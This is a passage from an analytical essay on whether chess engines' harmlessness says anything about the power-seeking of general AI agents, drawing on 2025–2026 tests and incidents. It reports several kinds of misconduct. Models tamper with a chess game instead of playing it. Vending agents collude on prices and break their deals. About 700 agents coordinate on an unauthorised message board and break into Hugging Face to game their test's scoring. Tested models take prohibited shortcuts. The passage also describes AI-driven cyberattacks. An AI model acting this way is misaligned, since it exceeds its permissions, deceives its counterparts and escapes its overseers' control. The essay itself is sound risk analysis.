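Operators have also used their systems for a narrow range of tasks. Leela Chess Zero succeeded at playing without its queen only long after engines had overtaken grandmasters, probably because hardly anyone had tried to train an engine for it. An agent that needed to win from a disadvantage would have had a reason to look for such abilities in itself. We can't tell how many other useful abilities operators have left unused in their systems.

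Trading and advertising are better tests than chess, because the operators want money and the skill helps them get it. Some of these operators have gained. Gwern describes how YouTube went from only predicting the next video a user would watch to choosing videos for their later effects on the user. According to the lead researcher, this improved YouTube more than any other single launch in two years. Companies that select videos and adverts with systems like this are among the richest in the world. They would have been rich anyway, and it is hard to work out how much of their wealth is due to AI. Even so, the reply should claim only that no operator has come to dominate everyone else.

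One reason human operators did not gain much power from narrow AI is that their rivals had similar systems. A skill that everyone can buy or download gives nobody much power over others. Stockfish and AlphaFold's predictions, for example, are free. Armies want power over their opponents and use narrow AI, but their opponents do too. No operator seems to have combined a strong desire for power with sole access to a superhuman skill that wins conflicts.

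The fact that no human operator of narrow AI has come to dominate the world is weak evidence about the power of general agents. Suppose someone thinks there was a 95% chance of seeing no such operator by now if superhuman agents could one day dominate the world, and a 99% chance if they could not. The likelihood ratio is about 0.96, so a 30% belief that such agents could dominate the world falls to about 29%.

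A more informative case would be an operator with sole access to a general AI that only answered questions. Gwern quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who expects such an AI to be "a source of immense power" that could give its operator a decisive advantage. Although Bostrom worries a great deal about AI, he agrees with the defenders of the reply that an AI needs no agency of its own to make someone powerful. They disagree about whether a skill broad enough to do this can exist, which the example of chess engine owners can't settle.

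### Defenders with the same tools

Even if agents are better than people with tools, they may not win a conflict, because their opponents would have tools too. Barak and Edelman suggest using short-term AI to monitor other AI systems, detect misinformation and make computers harder to break into. Grace imagines brilliant AI prosecutors facing equally brilliant AI defence lawyers, with verdicts much the same as before. This already happens in top-level correspondence chess, where both sides use engines and hardly anyone loses.

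But in chess both sides start with equal forces and the defender can draw, while in computer security one missed flaw can be enough for an attacker. Equal tools therefore don't guarantee equal chances, and the ten minutes a person needs to approve a response may decide the outcome. The defenders could let their AI respond without approval, but then they too would be relying on an agent.

*LLMs as a planning overhang* raises a related worry that large language models (LLMs) that make good plans on request, while not a threat to human survival by themselves, would speed up any dangerous agents that came later. The post considers the surprising conclusion that researchers should develop agents sooner and planning tools more slowly, so that fewer powerful tools would be available to the first influential agents. But defenders would have had those tools for longer and would know them better. How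 much that helps depends on how quickly the agents could learn to use them.

Defenders also need AI tools that won't work against them. Barak and Edelman think the tools would meet this requirement, because training with short-term rewards gives a system no incentive to form long-term plans. In their example, an AI programmer also writes the tests for its own future work. It could accept a low score now for writing a faulty test, then get easy high scores later. But its training rewards each task separately, so it never learns to do this.

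Critics have replied that companies will not keep basing rewards on such short periods. Suppose the AI programmer learns to hide its errors from the users who rate it in the first hour. Weeks later the company finds out, labels those cases as bad behaviour and trains the AI on them. The AI may learn not to hide errors, or it may learn to hide them only in ways the company won't notice later, which would give it a reason to care about what happens weeks from now. Barak and Edelman wrote that avoiding accidental long-term goals should be easier than giving an AI good ones. That may be true, but their defence requires almost all of the defenders' systems to avoid such goals, including those trained in a hurry.

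People can also side with an AI agent. The response to Grace that stressed speed also argues that keeping AI systems subordinate would require strict, worldwide rules against their owning wealth or using people as their agents, because many people could profit from helping them. An agent with no body or legal rights could rely on those of a human partner. The operator reply treats human agency as a limit on what machines can do, but an agent that could pay or persuade people could use their agency too.

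### Where people can stand in for an agent

Human direction probably substitutes well for machine direction when a task involves few important decisions, each decision can wait for a person, and the person can check the result. Choosing which disease a drug company should work on meets these conditions, as do most of the large decisions in science and business that Grace has in mind. If skilled tools have brought their operators little power in such cases, that is a fair reason to expect an agent with the same skills to gain little more.

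Human operators are a poor substitute for an AI's own agency when decisions are fast or very numerous, or when nobody can explain the best plan to the person in charge. Network defence requires fast decisions and trading requires many fast ones, so people have already had to let software act by itself in both. Whether long-term strategy also exposes the limits of human operators is disputed. If Barak and Edelman are right that unexplainable plans rarely work in the real world, a human leader with good advisers gives up very little. If they are wrong, judging agents by the operators' record would lead us to underestimate them most in the kind of planning that taking power would require.

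The operator reply does show that narrow superhuman skill has not been enough to dominate anyone when the people directing it have ordinary aims and their rivals have similar tools. That rules out the view that superhuman skill at any valuable task soon leads to control of the world once someone with goals is using it, but few people who worry about AI hold that view. They worry about systems that have many superhuman skills and don't have to wait for an operator.

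## What happened once systems had goals, broad knowledge and the means to act?

By late 2026, companies and researchers were giving general AI agents tasks that last hours or days. These agents have broad knowledge of the world and can write software, send email and spend money, often without a person approving each step. Compared with chess engines, they are a much more direct test of whether skill leads to power when a system also has goals, knowledge and the means to act.

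### Chess players that left the board

General models play chess far worse than engines do. OpenAI's o3 won a contest between eight of them in August 2025, but the organisers estimated its rating at only 1686, according to the news site Chessdom. By November 2026 the strongest, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, was rated about 2240 on a scale based on Lichess ratings, though from only 13 games. GPT-6 Astra was rated about 2000 and Claude Fable 5.2 about 1870. *LLMs vs Traditional Chess Engines* (2026) gives Stockfish a rating of 3653. The two scales aren't directly comparable, but the gap is clearly more than a thousand points.

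A model's chess rating is also a poor guide to what else it can do. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July 2026, has a rating of about 1590, no higher than that of a GPT-3.5 model from 2023 that could do far less outside chess.

In 2025, Palisade Research found that some general models altered the game instead of playing it when they faced a stronger chess engine. They could use a computer and knew the game was stored on one, so altering it didn't take much skill at chess or any goal beyond winning that game.

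So broader knowledge and more ways to act gave weak players a way to win that Stockfish doesn't have, as the objection from missing agency implies. The result is weak evidence about power, however, because nobody was trying to stop them. Tampering with an unguarded game is much easier than most of the schemes Arbital lists for winning a real match, such as bribing the referees.

### A year with a vending machine

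An agent that can earn money can use it to get other things, so several groups have tested agents by giving them a business. In 2025, two agents ran a large vending kiosk in a newspaper's offices, one as operator and the other as chief executive. They started with $1,000 and lost it. The news site Futurism reports that their purchases included a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish.

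These agents had a goal, broad knowledge of business and real money to spend. The kiosk shows that a system can have the broad knowledge and means to act that chess engines lack and still gain nothing.

Andon Labs, the AI safety company that helped run the kiosk, also tests agents in a simulated business called Vending-Bench 2. The agent has a year to make as much money as it can from a vending machine. It looks for products online, negotiates with suppliers by email, stocks the machine and sets prices. Demand changes with the weather and the season. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, some suppliers are hostile, some deliveries fail and customers demand refunds. A model's score is its average final balance over five runs.

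According to *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, the agent starts with $500, pays a fee of $2 a day and goes bankrupt if it misses ten days of payments. An agent that did nothing would run out of money after 250 days and go bankrupt before the end of the year, so keeping the $500 requires some successful trading.

In August 2026, Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* reported on a version in which Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 ran competing machines on a busy San Francisco street. The agents could email each other under pseudonyms and soon began coordinating prices. GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price and then sold below it. Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182.

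Unlike a chess engine, these agents tried to make deals with their competitors, and at least one broke the deal it had proposed. Critics of the chess comparison had expected this kind of behaviour from systems with a broader world model.

The amount of money Opus 5 made is less impressive. If it also began with $500, it multiplied its money by 22 but gained only about $29 a day. One machine has a limited number of customers, so a second equally good year would add about another $11,000 rather than multiply the balance by 22 again. An agent that could buy more machines or start another business might do much better, but the simulation gives no evidence about that.

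We also can't tell from these results how much of the improvement since the newspaper kiosk comes from better models and how much from the simulation being easier than a real office. Vending-Bench gives successive models the same small budget, but doesn't test them against experienced people or with real customers.

### Directing research

Agents have done better at choosing experiments. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) contains eight open-ended problems in AI research, on topics such as selecting training data and making models resist hostile prompts. Each participant, human or model, could use one powerful AI chip for up to 40 hours. The participant described an experiment, a separate AI agent wrote the code and ran it, and the participant read the results and decided what to try next.

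Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, at least two for each problem, and used the best human attempt at each problem as the standard. The experts and the models directed the same coding agent, which was not told whether its instructions came from a person or a model. The experiment is therefore a fairly clean test of an assumption behind the operator reply, that people can direct a skilled tool about as well as a machine can.

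The main measure compares how much computing power the expert and the model need to reach the same score:

efficiency = hours the expert needs / hours the model needs

Claude Opus 5.5 had an efficiency of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), compared with 0.03 for GPT-4, from 2023. Opus 5.5 directed the work on these problems better than experts did, and about 32 times more cheaply. Its attempts cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert's, including the expert's pay.

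Since December 2025, the efficiency of the leading models has doubled about every three months. Their final scores have improved much more slowly, doubling every 14.6 months since 2023 with no sign of speeding up. Both can be true because extra computing power has diminishing returns. Suppose a participant's score *S* depends on computing power *C* as

*S* = *a* + *b* · log₂ *C*

so that each doubling of *C* adds *b* to the score. A model that scores *d* higher than the expert at every budget then has an efficiency of 2^(*d*/*b*). If *b* is 0.1 and the expert's final score is 1, a model with a final score of 1.12 would be 2.3 times as efficient. A small improvement in the result can therefore save a lot of time. Whether the return to skill looks large or small depends on whether somebody wants the same result sooner or a better result in the end.

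The comparison favours the models in one respect, because Jaffe and Sherburn didn't let the experts use AI to design experiments or interpret the results. An expert advised by Opus 5.5 might do as well as Opus 5.5 alone, and Grace's argument is about people with such tools.

Each problem also came with a quick and reliable way to score progress, which most research lacks. Jaffe and Sherburn removed the scoring method from four of the problems and described the aim only in general terms. Claude Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With only four problems, the drop could be due to chance. The experts never tried the harder version, so they might have done worse on it too.

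Models still have weaknesses that matter in research. The best experts first measured how much results varied when they ran the same experiment twice, and later ignored improvements smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check. Models and experts were alike in one respect, as none of the 540 model submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified, and none of the experts' submissions, contained a truly new component.

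Jaffe and Sherburn chose the problems themselves, and models seem to be worse at judging which research is worth doing. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to choose the better of two AI safety research proposals. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% for agreement between researchers. But this test measures agreement with experts' opinions, and nobody knows which proposals would have led to better results.

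TasteVal also gives a rare estimate of how much more accurate models' predictions could become. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from descriptions of the experiments and the results of earlier ones. They then ran 24 experiments nine times each to measure how much scores vary by chance, which limits how accurate any prediction can be. The models had closed about half the gap between the accuracy of guessing that the next score will equal the last and that limit. This is evidence that they can still improve, which is missing for forecasting contests.

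Better research skill could matter a great deal for power if it speeds up AI development. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their trend into the AI Futures Model, which is used to forecast AI progress, the probability that better research judgement alone could make progress accelerate without further help rose from 51% to 88%. They call this a naive extrapolation rather than a forecast, since it assumes that results from one chip carry over to the much larger experiments at leading companies.

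Any power from these gains would go first to the companies that run the models, though rivals with similar models would cancel out much of it.

### Into another company's systems

The clearest case of agents acting outside their task happened in July 2026. During a test of their computer security skills, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, which evaluates AI models, investigated the agents' behaviour with Redwood Research, an AI safety group. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises their findings.

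Between 7 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately used an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Their most common reason was to learn how the test's scoring worked so they could trick it. Greenblatt reports that they rarely seemed motivated to deceive people.

The agents' goal was hardly more ambitious than winning a chess game. But unlike a chess engine, they knew that some system scored their work and that another company might hold useful information, and they had ways to reach it. Most of the activity came from an unreleased internal OpenAI model. GPT-5.6 Sol, which plays chess no better than a club player, accounted for about 5%.

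The agents' cooperation is at least as important as their skill. More than 50 of them posted on the board within a few hours of its first message. Some ended their own attempts at the test in order to collect information for the others, and one passed its work to another agent that had a larger budget. Grace attributes human power mainly to shared knowledge and cooperation, and hundreds of these agents began to share and divide work without anyone telling them to.

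The agents' behaviour also doesn't fit neatly into Barak and Edelman's distinction between short-term and long-term goals. A test score is a short-term goal, but the agents pursued it through projects that lasted days and involved many agents. An agent that gives up its own attempt in order to help the group isn't simply trying to raise its own score.

According to the part of the full report reproduced in beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three investigators spent a total of six days at OpenAI. They agreed with the company not to examine how far the break-in went or how well its safeguards worked. OpenAI has since disclosed that its agents had used unauthorised message boards since May, and that their intrusion into its own systems continued after 13 July. There is no public sign that the agents kept any access, but the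 investigation did not set out to determine whether they had.

The Decoder, an AI news site, reports that METR had documented dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested five leading models on security tasks, and all five took shortcuts that the rules prohibited, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. When the researchers asked about the shortcuts afterwards, the models said less than half the time that taking them was wrong.

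In TasteVal, by contrast, Jaffe and Sherburn checked for cheating and found none in the official submissions of the latest leading models. They think this was partly because they had written the instructions carefully and left few opportunities to cheat. Whether agents look for a way around their task seems to depend on how tempting the alternatives are, and perhaps also on whether the agents think they can succeed honestly. The agent that started the message board in July had decided that its task had no legitimate solution.

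### Cheaper attacks

People have also used AI agents to attack computer networks. In November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said it had seen "a marked rise" in such attacks since September. It judged that the agents were faster, cheaper and more persistent than people working without them (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). None of the weaknesses they exploited were new, and ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly all of the attacks.

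This supports the view that real systems limit what more capable attackers can do, since an organisation that had already fixed the known weaknesses was mostly safe. But lower costs can increase an attacker's power without any new technique. Suppose one organisation in a hundred has an old, unfixed weakness, and an attempt costs £100. An attacker with £10,000 can try 100 organisations and get into about one. If agents reduce the cost to £1, the same money pays for 10,000 attempts and about 100 break-ins. If defenders then fix nine tenths of the weaknesses, the attacker still gets into about ten organisations.

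Barak and Edelman hope that defenders with AI tools will hold off attackers who also have such tools. David Chismon, an NCSC official, recently warned that AI would probably help attackers more in the short term, because automated defences are not yet reliable enough. But Martin reports that the agents' attacks are noisy and therefore easy to detect, at least for now.

The November judgement was about attacks that had already happened, often with cheap models that anyone can download, and did not measure what the best models can do. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both models had broken into the institute's hardest simulated network without human help in every completed run. AISI had not deliberately left a way in. GPT-5.6 Sol, released about two months before GPT-6 Astra, had failed every time. AISI had switched off the models'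 safeguards against such use, so the public versions might have refused. The same month, the NCSC published a warning titled *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*.

A model can go from total failure to total success without an enormous increase in skill. Suppose an attack takes 20 steps and a single failure ends it. A model that succeeds at each step 80% of the time completes the attack about once in 90 attempts, while one that succeeds 99% of the time completes it in four out of five. When a task requires many steps in a row, the largest gains come late, as the model becomes reliable at each step.

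AISI's result makes the November judgement a weak basis for predicting attacks in 2027. It doesn't show that the models could take over a well-defended company, because a simulated network has no staff who might notice the attack and change their defences.

### What the agents kept

The agents that got into Hugging Face weren't superhuman at most things, but for a few days they had some power over another company's systems, which no chess engine has ever had. The critics therefore seem to be right that the engines were harmless largely because they lacked goals, broad knowledge and the means to act, and that their record was a poor guide to systems that have more of these.

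Defenders of the inference can reply that no agent is known to have gained lasting control of anything. The best vending agent earned only simulated money. The agents in TasteVal produced results for the researchers who ran them, and the proceeds of AI-assisted crime presumably went to people. If intelligence brought power as quickly as some people fear, we might expect at least one agent to have used temporary access to gain money, computing power or influence that lasted.

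How much weight this deserves depends on what we should have expected by 2026. AI has beaten the best people at some problems in mathematics and roughly matched them at forecasting, but agents still make mistakes that would ruin a plan for gaining power, and people can usually switch them off. Highly capable agents have been common for only about a year, which is a short time to build up anything lasting.

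Suppose that if superhuman agents could one day take control from people, there was a 97% chance that no agent would have lasting control by now, and that if they could not, the chance was 99.9%. The likelihood ratio is about 0.97, which lowers a 30% belief that they could take control to about 29%. The absence of a takeover by today's agents is better evidence than its absence among chess engines, but it still isn't strong.

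The July break-in is more informative about one part of that hypothesis, that something would lead an agent to use its skill to gain power. As an illustration, suppose that part had a probability of 74% beforehand, and the incident was twice as likely if it is true as if it is false. Its probability then rises to 85%. With the other three parts unchanged at 74%, the probability of the whole hypothesis rises from 30% to about 34%. Someone who thinks that cheating on a test has little to do with seeking power should use a smaller ratio.

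Human oversight explains less of the record than one might expect. Agents had used unauthorised message boards for about two months before the break-in, so they had some opportunity to do more than cheat. As far as anyone has reported, they mostly used that opportunity to improve their test results. They may not have been capable of anything more ambitious, or an agent trying to get a good score may have little use for another company's computers once the test is over. An agent with a year-long goal, like the one in Vending-Bench, would have more reason to keep what it gained.
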